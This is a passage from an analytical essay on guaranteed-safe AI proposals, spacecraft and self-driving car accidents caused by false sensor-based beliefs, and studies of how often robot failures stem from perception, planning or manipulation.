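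Nora Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (early 2025) argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model can show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. Researchers could rule out that a virus can infect people by checking that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, without simulating a body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. In goal-test terms, Ammann accepts more missed successes to get fewer false ones. She considers the approach suitable for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

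Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had criticised the proposal in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, called it "vaporware" in a comment on Ammann's reply. He doubted that anyone could build models that were both reliably cautious and informative enough to be useful. He also found it odd to plan for monitoring a system that supposedly came with a guarantee. This objection is weak if the guarantee is conditional, since monitoring can reveal when its conditions no longer hold.

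Steve Omohundro, who supports the proposal, answered the biology example differently. He suggested that a DNA synthesis machine make only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. A program can check exactly whether a sequence is on the list, so the machine would not have to predict whether it is harmful. This replaces the predicate "harmless" with "on the list", which is far easier to verify, but the listed sequences are harmless only if the board judged them correctly.

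*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research priority, but describes suitable abstractions of physical laws as "challenging to construct". The largest practical test was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the British government research agency ARIA. The programme originally planned to demonstrate guarantees for physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained a shift towards verifying software and hardware. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has since dropped a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical processes, and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

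ARIA attributes these changes to AI's unexpectedly fast progress, not to the critics' objections, but the new focus still favours the domain where predicates are easiest to ground. A proof about a program's memory can refer directly to the stored values, whereas a proof about a cup in a kitchen needs a camera or another sensor to connect it to the real cup. Existing physical projects will run to completion, but less of the programme will now test whether guarantees can cover that connection.

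Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the programme's May 2026 thesis that as AI does more of the proof work, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools that help people audit both, along with run-time checks that compare observations with the world model. Such a check could catch slipping wheels if the robot also had beacons, but it would miss a bowl that the detector consistently labels as a cup, because every observation would match the prediction.

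## Accidents caused by a false belief about one condition

A proof about an agent's choices does not show that its beliefs are true. In each of these five accidents, a spacecraft or a car acted on a wrong judgement about one condition. The row for Mars Polar Lander gives the most probable explanation, which no flight data confirm.

| System | Condition its software accepted | Actual situation | What it did |
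|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | A leg has touched the ground | 40 metres above Mars | Switched off its engines |
| Schiaparelli, 2016 | The lander is near or below ground level | 3.7 km above Mars | Switched off its thrusters |
| Hakuto-R, 2023 | The altitude is zero | About 5 km above the Moon | Descended slowly until its fuel ran out |
| Uber test car, 2018 | The object ahead is not moving into the car's path | A woman was walking across the road | Drove on |
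| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | Something has hit the side of the car | The car had hit a woman with its front | Pulled over |

The landers worked through a fixed sequence of phases, and the cars chose their paths from what their sensors detected. None of these systems was a planner with a symbolic goal like in(cup, sink). But all five turned sensor readings into a definite judgement and acted on it, so their errors can be traced through the same steps as the kitchen robot's. The accidents give no evidence about whether storing goals explicitly makes such errors more likely.

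These accidents show that a false belief about one condition can be enough to destroy a spacecraft. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because people investigate crashes far more thoroughly than uneventful landings and journeys.

### A touchdown signal that stayed in memory

Mars Polar Lander had to switch off its descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it might tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact. The software read every sensor 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traces the loss to this software. The probable sequence was:

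1. About 1,500 metres up, the legs unfolded, and the jolt set off at least one sensor. In ground tests these false signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more produces two positive readings in a row.
2. The software set a variable called IndicatorState to "true" for that leg.
3. The false signal ended. At 40 metres, the software tested the sensor for faults. The sensor correctly read "no touchdown", so it passed.
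4. Nothing had set IndicatorState back to "false". The software now had a recorded touchdown, a healthy sensor and permission to act, so it switched off the engines.
5. The lander was already falling at 13 metres per second. It hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

The stored value resembles the in(cup, sink) atom that stays on the robot's list after somebody has taken the cup away, except that the stored value was never true. Engineers corrected the program for the next lander with one line that resets IndicatorState before each comparison of readings.

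Several tests came close to revealing the error. The system requirements said not to use the sensors until shortly before landing, but engineers left this sentence out when they copied the requirements into the software specification, so nobody tested it. In June 1998, according to JPL, a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring mistake kept the sensors from registering anything. The team fixed the wiring and didn't repeat the test. In another test, the software correctly handled a simulated sensor stuck on "touchdown", which gave the engineers some confidence in it. The fault was found during a test of the next lander, when an engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised that the engines later cut out.

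The lander sent no data during its descent, so the evidence comes from the ground. In both tests under Martian temperatures, for example, at least one leg gave a false signal long enough to cause a shutdown. Casani (2000), who chaired the review board, told Congress in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* that the evidence was compelling but that the board could not rule out other causes.

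### An altitude below the ground

Schiaparelli, a test lander of the European Space Agency (ESA), transmitted data during its descent, so investigators could trace how the error developed. Tolker-Nielsen (2017) describes the sequence in *ExoMars 2016*.

The lander calculated its orientation by adding up the rotation rates from a motion sensor. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than the sensor could measure, and the sensor set a warning flag. While the flag was set, the software calculated as if the lander were turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The estimated orientation was off by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

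The radar altimeter then measured the distance r to the ground along the lander's axis. To get the altitude h, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the estimated tilt θ:

h = r cos θ

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a correct radar distance of 3.7 km becomes an altitude of about −3.6 km. The software released the parachute because the altitude was below the limit for doing so. It fired the thrusters and then used a second test to decide when to stop them, based on the lander's energy. Per kilogram, this is:

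E = gh + v²/2

Here g is Martian gravity, about 3.7 m/s², and v is the speed. The thrusters stop when E falls below a threshold. With h at −3.6 km, E is negative at any speed below roughly 160 metres per second, so the test passed as soon as the software allowed, after three seconds. The lander fell for about 34 seconds and struck the ground at about 150 metres per second, a speed at which E would still have been negative. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* adds that the lander had switched on its ground systems as if it had landed.

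The software compared the radar with the motion sensor, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar data anyway, because the designers had reasoned that landing without the radar was impossible. It never checked its estimate of the orientation, and it had no check to reject a negative altitude. Such a check would also have needed a fallback orientation. Assuming that the lander was hanging upright from its parachute might have been enough, since by then it was swinging by less than 3 degrees.

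Testing could hardly have found the problem, because the simulators' parachute model left out sideways movement during inflation and engineers couldn't feed simulated motion into the sensor on the test bench. The tests therefore relied on the same mistaken assumption as the design, which is the weakness Smith saw in checking a program against a model.

### A correct reading rejected as a fault

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, Hakuto-R, in April 2023. As the lander approached its landing site, it flew over the rim of a crater, where the ground drops by about 3 km. The altitude measured by its laser rangefinder rose sharply and differed from the expected altitude by more than the software allowed. According to ispace's explanation, quoted by Digital Trends, the software wrongly attributed the difference to "an abnormal value reported by the sensor" and blocked the sensor's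 altitude data from then on. The rangefinder had been right, as Mehta points out in *Moon Monday #129*, and the designers had included this filter to protect the lander against hardware failures.

The lander continued to rely on its own altitude estimate. ispace (2023) found that this estimate had reached zero when the lander was still about 5 km above the surface. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and, ispace believes, fell. The flight data show that the estimate was wrong, but ispace describes the software's behaviour only as the "most likely reason" for the error. The company had also changed the landing site, which Digital Trends describes as a complicating factor.

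If a lander is still descending when its estimated altitude is zero, that is good evidence that the estimate is wrong. A rule that then resumed using the rangefinder could have corrected the estimate while there was still fuel.

On all three landers, at least one sensor was giving a correct reading when the software made its mistake. Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors read "no touchdown", Schiaparelli's radar measured the right distance, and Hakuto-R's rangefinder measured the right altitude. The software on Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R detected a conflict between two sources, but the conflict didn't show which one was wrong, and in both cases the software used the wrong estimate. The goal was sound in every case, since a lander should stop its engines when it reaches the ground.

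### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

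The label kept changing, for instance between "vehicle" and "other". According to *Blind Spot*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the crash, each new label reset the tracking, so the software lost the earlier positions it needed to work out where the object was heading. One and a half seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. Moments later, it classified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course.

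If the software had kept her earlier positions, it could probably have worked out that something was crossing the road, even without a correct label. In Coradeschi and Saffiotti's terms, the software failed at anchoring, because when it relabelled the object, it lost the link to its earlier measurements.

The system's rules were also at fault. Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. The developers had also disabled the car's emergency braking and steering because these features behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was travelling at 40 miles per hour and was about 21 metres from the pedestrian. Stopping from that speed on a dry road takes about 23 metres of hard braking, so by this rough calculation, braking fully at that moment would have reduced the impact speed to around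 10 miles per hour. The remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone.

### A collision on the wrong side

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car; the error came after the impact.

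According to Carrier Management (2024), the woman fell, and little of her body except her legs was in view of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. One wheel ran over her before the car stopped. The software then classified the frontal impact as a side collision. The car was supposed to pull over after a side collision instead of staying where it was, so it moved off again and dragged her.

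Pulling over after a minor side collision is a reasonable rule because it gets the car out of traffic, so the objective can be seen as sound and only the condition as false. But the car had been tracking a person until the moment of impact and then lost her. In effect, it treated her as absent because it couldn't locate her, much as a planner under the closed-world assumption treats a cup it hasn't seen as absent. A rule against moving until the car had located everyone it had just been tracking would have kept it still, even though it had misclassified the collision.

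Cruise itself commissioned the investigation, as Koopman (2024) notes in an analysis of the crash. The technical findings reflect badly on the company, which makes them easier to believe.

### Recalls that blame both the condition and the rule

Waymo, which runs the largest fleet of driverless taxis in the United States, has filed several recalls since late 2025 that describe its cars' mistakes in some detail. In one of them, the car perceived the hazard correctly, so better sensors would not have helped. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it couldn't cross, and then slow down without stopping.

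The recall over school buses involved both kinds of error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and then drove past it before the children had finished boarding or getting off. The software had determined that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and one of its rules was to stop impeding such vehicles. This determination was presumably false in most cases, since a bus loading children isn't trying to move. The rule had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, until an update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The police issued 12 citations, but there were no collisions.

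Waymo's remedy was to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. This protects the children even if the software still misjudges what the bus is about to do.

A car that stops correctly for a school bus can still drive past too early if it wrongly treats the bus's signals as off. On 12 January 2026, after the update, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Like ViPlan, Waymo had turned a predicate into a yes-no question, but a person answered it instead of a vision-language model. The wrong answer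 replaced a judgement that had kept the car stationary. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

In spring 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly entered freeway construction zones, in one case by driving between the cones that closed off a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to "failing to recognize the construction zone", to giving priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both. It doesn't break down the incidents by cause. All of Waymo's driverless cars had the remedy by the end of June. It addressed both causes and also made cars slow down when they detected that they *might* be in a construction zone.

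The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix. In the meantime, it has stopped its driverless cars from using freeways, so that safety there doesn't depend on the cars recognising a closed lane.

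## How often field failures come from perception rather than planning

Surveys of ordinary failures are a better guide than accident reports to how often perception is at fault, but their results vary by type of machine. In driverless-car tests in California, perception problems were the most common reason for ending automated driving. In older ground robots, moving parts and control systems failed most often. In recent laboratory and simulation studies, robots fail mostly while grasping and placing objects, and perception failures are either nearly as common or not counted separately. None of the field surveys counts how often a machine wrongly judges whether it has achieved its goal.

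### How researchers assign a cause

Suppose the kitchen robot tries 100 times to pick up the cup. In 30 attempts, its estimate of the cup's position is too far off for a grasp. In 50, the fingers would slip off the cup even with a perfect estimate. If the two faults are independent, both occur in 15 attempts, so 65 attempts fail.

| How researchers assign the cause | Failures attributed to perception |
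|---|---|
| Earliest error in each attempt | 30 of 65 |
| Failures that a perfect position estimate would prevent | 15 of 65 |
| What a video of the gripper shows | Possibly none |

On video, the gripper comes up empty in every failed attempt, so a viewer may record all 65 as grasping failures. The share of failures attributed to perception is therefore 46%, 23% or zero for the same robot, depending on how the failures are classified.

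Operators' logs record only what people noticed at the time, and a logged failure can fit more than one cause. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz sorted such reports by cause. They quote an entry about a dive by Sentry, an underwater research robot, in which the operators wrote that a methane sensor on its recovery hook had caused uneven drag, so the robot wandered off its survey lines. This could count as a hardware failure, or as a human error because people had attached the sensor there.

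Engineers' reports and bug records contain more technical detail, but they cover only the problems that engineers investigated. Bug records may also miss perception errors, because a network can mistake a bowl for a cup without any bug in its code.

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) caused the failures themselves to measure what video can reveal. In a simulator, they weakened the robot's grip or made the object heavier or more slippery, then trained classifiers to identify which change had made the robot drop it. A classifier that used force and gripper readings was right 99% of the time. The best one that used images was right only 55% of the time, when guessing would give about 35%. The simulator doesn't draw weight or friction, so images were bound to do worse, but a camera in a real kitchen can't record them directly either. Images worked much better for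 identifying why a robot had failed to find an object, with 91% accuracy.

Researchers now often have language models suggest the causes of failures, which adds another source of error. Pathak and Krishna tested six small open models and found that the models' diagnoses depended on how the question was laid out. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested this way, the model chose "cannot be determined" 78% to 100% of the time when that option was listed last, but at most 6% of the time when it was listed first.

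Rerunning a task with one component's output replaced by perfect information shows how much fixing that component would help. This method misses the component's errors in attempts that still fail because of a second fault, such as the 15 in which the cup would have slipped anyway. It also usually requires a simulator, because nobody can give a robot in a real kitchen the exact position of every object.

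Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the earliest-error method in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*. They ignored errors that the robot later corrected and attributed each failure to the earliest remaining error that kept it from finishing the task. For example, if the robot never grasps an object, its later failure to place the object counts as a grasping failure. A language model proposed the causes, and people checked them against videos, logs and the simulator's record of where everything was. Three reviewers working independently agreed on the broad category for 26 of 30 sampled failures.

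### What failed in the field

The best-known early surveys cover search-and-rescue and military ground robots. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of 15 robot models, including one study of the rescue work at the World Trade Center. The robots averaged 6 to 20 hours between failures. In one study, effectors (the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings) caused 50% of the failures. In another, the control system caused 54%. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) had also found that effectors and control systems were the most common sources of physical failure, based on 44 failures from 13 studies.

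In *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (2004), Carlson, Murphy and Nelson tracked 15 robots over three years. The average time between failures was 24 hours, and the robots were available only 54% of the time. The control system caused 32% of the failures, more than any other part. The times between failures varied so widely that Carlson and colleagues warned against using the averages to predict future failures.

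These surveys are weak evidence of how well robots perceive, because a person watching video often did the perceiving. Carlson and Murphy list insufficient bandwidth for video among the common causes of failure. Poor video could make an operator misjudge a doorway, but the error could easily be classified as a communication problem.

Gerald Steinbauer later used a questionnaire to ask teams in RoboCup, an international robotics competition, about faults in their robots. The frequencies he reported therefore depended on the teams' own estimates.

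In 2018, Subho Banerjee and colleagues published a study of 5,328 disengagements of driverless cars over about 1.1 million miles of testing in California. A disengagement occurs when the car or its test driver ends automated driving. The researchers attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems, and more of these to perception than to driving decisions, so perception accounted for more than 32% of all disengagements. This is the most direct field evidence on the question, but the manufacturers wrote the disengagement reports, each in its own terms. Drivers also often take over before a mistake has any effect, so many disengagements are not failures in the sense of a robot dropping a cup.

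In 2020, Joshua Garcia and colleagues classified 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving programs, and found more in planning than in perception. This ranking differs from Banerjee's, but the two are compatible because engineers can reduce a network's perception errors by retraining it, without fixing a bug in the code.

Among deployed robots, Sentry provides newer data. Thierauf and Scheutz analysed reports on 445 dives, the latest from 2024:

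| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problems | 253 | 57% |
| Something deviated from the plan, but the robot completed its mission | 168 | 38% |
| Mission aborted | 24 | 5% |

The dives totaled about 5,400 hours, and 192 dives had at least one problem. That is one dive with a problem about every 28 hours of operation, similar to the 24 hours between failures in Carlson's follow-up, although the two studies define failure differently.

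Two language models sorted the problems into hardware, software, environment and human error, and the researchers settled the cases where the models disagreed. Hardware problems were the most common, but no category accounted for a majority. Perception failures have no category of their own and can fall under several of the four. For example, a flooded sensor is a hardware problem, while a duplicate process that keeps a sensor's data from reaching the navigation system is a software problem. Either may cause the robot to lose track of where it is.

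The newest reports on deployed cars don't settle the question either, since Waymo's recall over construction zones doesn't break the incidents down by cause.

### Breakdowns from laboratories and simulators

Researchers can examine failures much more closely in a laboratory or simulator, but the results depend on the tasks and the robot they choose. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, a robot in simulated kitchens completed 80% of single-skill tasks but only 19 of 100 longer tasks that required moving between work areas. Of the 81 failures, 43 came from manipulation, 21 from navigation and positioning, and 17 from planning.

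None of the three categories is for perception, but perception errors probably occur in all of them. A failure counts as manipulation if the robot misjudges where a cup is and misses it, and as navigation if the robot misjudges its distance from the counter and stops too far away. Many of the planning failures occurred because the planner lost track of what it had already done, and so had a false belief about the state of the task.

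Dey, Van Gool and Paudel (2026) count perception failures separately in *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation*. They analysed 352 simulated attempts at tasks with up to ten subgoals, and 231 of those attempts failed. Manipulation and perception accounted for the largest shares of the failures. In many of the perception failures, the robot never located the object it was supposed to move. The next largest category was task grounding, in which the robot, for example, chose the wrong container or moved objects in the wrong order.

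A breakdown of failures by cause includes a perception error only if the attempt fails. Dey and colleagues reproduce a status message from a robot that was putting oranges on a plate. The message listed one orange as "on the table, outside every container", but also recorded that the robot had lifted it and was holding it in its gripper. The software had measured the orange as 23 centimetres tall, apparently because it assumed the fruit reached down to the table. A failure survey would not include this mistake if the robot still completed its task.

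In *CuriousBot*, Wang, Fermoselle and colleagues (2026) studied a real Spot robot that explored rooms by opening drawers, flipping boxes and lifting cloths. They classified a failure as *perception* if an inaccurate map or a detection error led to a bad plan or movement, as *decision* if the planner chose badly despite a correct map, and as *action* if the robot failed to carry out a correct plan. These definitions clearly separate perception from planning, but the robot succeeded in 41 of 50 runs, and nine failures are too few to estimate the share of each cause.

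In *UniManip*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot arm on 16 tasks, such as putting an orange on a yellow plate, with ten attempts each. In nine of the tasks, they added distractors, objects the robot might pick up by mistake. Their system succeeded in 150 of the 160 attempts. The results for each task show that at most three of the ten failures could have involved grasping a distractor, so at least seven had another cause, such as a poor grasp or a bad placement.

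π₀, an older vision-language-action model run on the same arm, had the opposite weakness. When Liu and colleagues asked it to put a strawberry on a plate and placed an apple nearby, it took the apple nine times out of ten. So the ranking of causes can reverse when a different program controls the same arm.

UniManip also recovered from some of its recognition errors. In two of the tasks with an orange, it grasped a distractor in three of 20 attempts but still completed all 20. UniManip compares the object in its gripper with the instruction, so it can put a wrong object back and try again.

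### Giving the robot perfect information

HomeRobot, a 2023 benchmark, tests robots that find and move household objects. In simulation, the robots succeeded much more often when they received perfect labels for every object than when they used a real object detector. Most attempts failed even with perfect labels, so perception was a major problem but not the only one.

In a larger comparison, *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI coding agents that controlled simulated robots on 391 difficult tasks in two settings. In the standard setting, agents had only the robot's sensors and usually could not start over. In the privileged setting, they could read the simulator's complete state and reset it as often as they liked. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 30% of the tasks in the standard setting and 77% in the privileged one.

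Perfect information explains only part of this gap. When the researchers tested the advantages separately, resets helped GPT-6 Astra more than exact knowledge of where the objects were. For steps that required precision, exact knowledge didn't help on its own, but resets did. A plausible reason is that an agent can know exactly where a peg is without knowing how it will move when the robot pushes it, which the agent can learn by trying.

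The researchers also identified the step at which each failed attempt went wrong. To put a tomato in a closed fridge, for instance, an agent must open the fridge, put the tomato inside and close the fridge. On any given task, agents tended to fail at the same step in both settings, usually the first. If poor perception were the main difficulty, agents with perfect information would probably get further before failing. However, the breakdown by step does not separate perception failures from planning failures.

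CuriousBot's comparison instead removes errors of action. Three vision-language models chose the robot's actions from camera images, and a person carried them out. The models succeeded in only 22% to 32% of the runs, and faulty movements could not have caused their failures. The full CuriousBot system, which did its own manipulation, succeeded in 82%. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so newer ones might do better. The test also doesn't show whether the models misread the images or read them correctly and chose the wrong actions.

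### Fixing early failures exposes later ones

A breakdown of failures underestimates problems that occur late in a task, because a robot that fails early, for example by choosing the wrong cup, never reaches the later steps. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* shows the size of this effect. The researchers left the network that controls the robot's movements unchanged, but they gave the planner examples of how to do each task and let it search earlier camera images. They also had the robot check whether it was close enough to an object before reaching for it, and let it correct the position of its gripper.

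They then repeated the same 100 attempts from the same starting positions. Each row of the table shows what happened to the attempts that had a given outcome with the original system:

| Original outcome | Success with aids | Planning failure with aids | Navigation failure with aids | Manipulation failure with aids | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Planning failure | 9 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 17 |
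| Navigation failure | 12 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| Manipulation failure | 9 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 43 |
| **Total** | **47** | **1** | **5** | **47** | **100** |

Successes rose from 19 to 47, but manipulation failures also rose, from 43 to 47. The aids turned nine of the original manipulation failures into successes. However, 12 attempts that had previously failed in planning or navigation now reached manipulation and failed there, and one attempt that had previously succeeded now failed in manipulation.

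Manipulation's share of all failures rose from 53% to 89%. The extra manipulation failures came almost entirely from attempts that had previously ended earlier. The table doesn't show how often each grasp succeeded, so we can't entirely rule out that the robot became clumsier.

The experiment also tests whether the reviewers assigned causes accurately. If they did, improving one stage should mostly rescue attempts that had failed at that stage. The researchers added the aids in four steps and recorded 40 changes from failure to success. In 29 of these, the aid addressed the stage that the reviewers had blamed. The match is imperfect partly because an aid can help at more than one stage.

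The same effect complicates comparisons between old and new robots. Carlson and Murphy's robots broke down so often that many tasks would have ended before a subtle perception error could matter. As hardware becomes more reliable, perception can account for a larger share of failures without getting any worse.

### Perception errors are not the same as false goal tests

Perception can fail at any point in a task, and many perception errors have nothing to do with the decision to stop. If the kitchen robot can't find the cup, perception has failed, but the goal test may correctly return "false" the whole time. But if the robot finds the cup, drops it on the draining board and stops because it believes the cup is in the sink, the goal test has failed. A breakdown of failures by cause would probably count this as a placement failure.

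The earliest-error method attributes each failure to the first mistake, so it almost never counts false goal tests. A false success usually follows an earlier mistake that left the goal unachieved, and the method records that mistake as the cause. A robot could therefore report success after every failed attempt and still have almost no failures attributed to its goal test. The main exception is a test that returns "true" before the robot has done anything.

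The field studies don't count false goal tests separately either. Sentry's operators described what happened on each dive, and the analysis of their reports didn't compare the outcome with the robot's own assessment. A disengagement report records that automated driving ended, but not whether the car wrongly believed it had achieved a goal.

Dey and colleagues come closer, because they record how each failed attempt ended separately from what caused it. In 79% of the failures, the robot stopped before its time ran out, because it had used up its planning turns, given up or wrongly declared success. False successes therefore make up at most 79% of the failures. Some of the task-grounding failures also resemble missed successes, since the robot moved objects that were already where they belonged.

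Direct counts of false success come from benchmarks such as RUIBench and CodeActionBench, not from deployed robots. *Embodied First Exam* can't provide a similar count of missed successes for most of its tasks, because in the standard setting the simulator usually reports a success and ends the attempt, so the agent doesn't have to recognise that it has finished.

To measure these errors in the field, operators would have to record whether the robot classified each task as a success and check the result independently. The balance between the two errors would also change as the robot improved. Suppose a goal test wrongly accepts 10% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes. The original system in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* succeeded 19 times in 100, so the test would produce about eight false successes and two missed ones. The improved system succeeded 47 times, so the test would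 produce about five of each.
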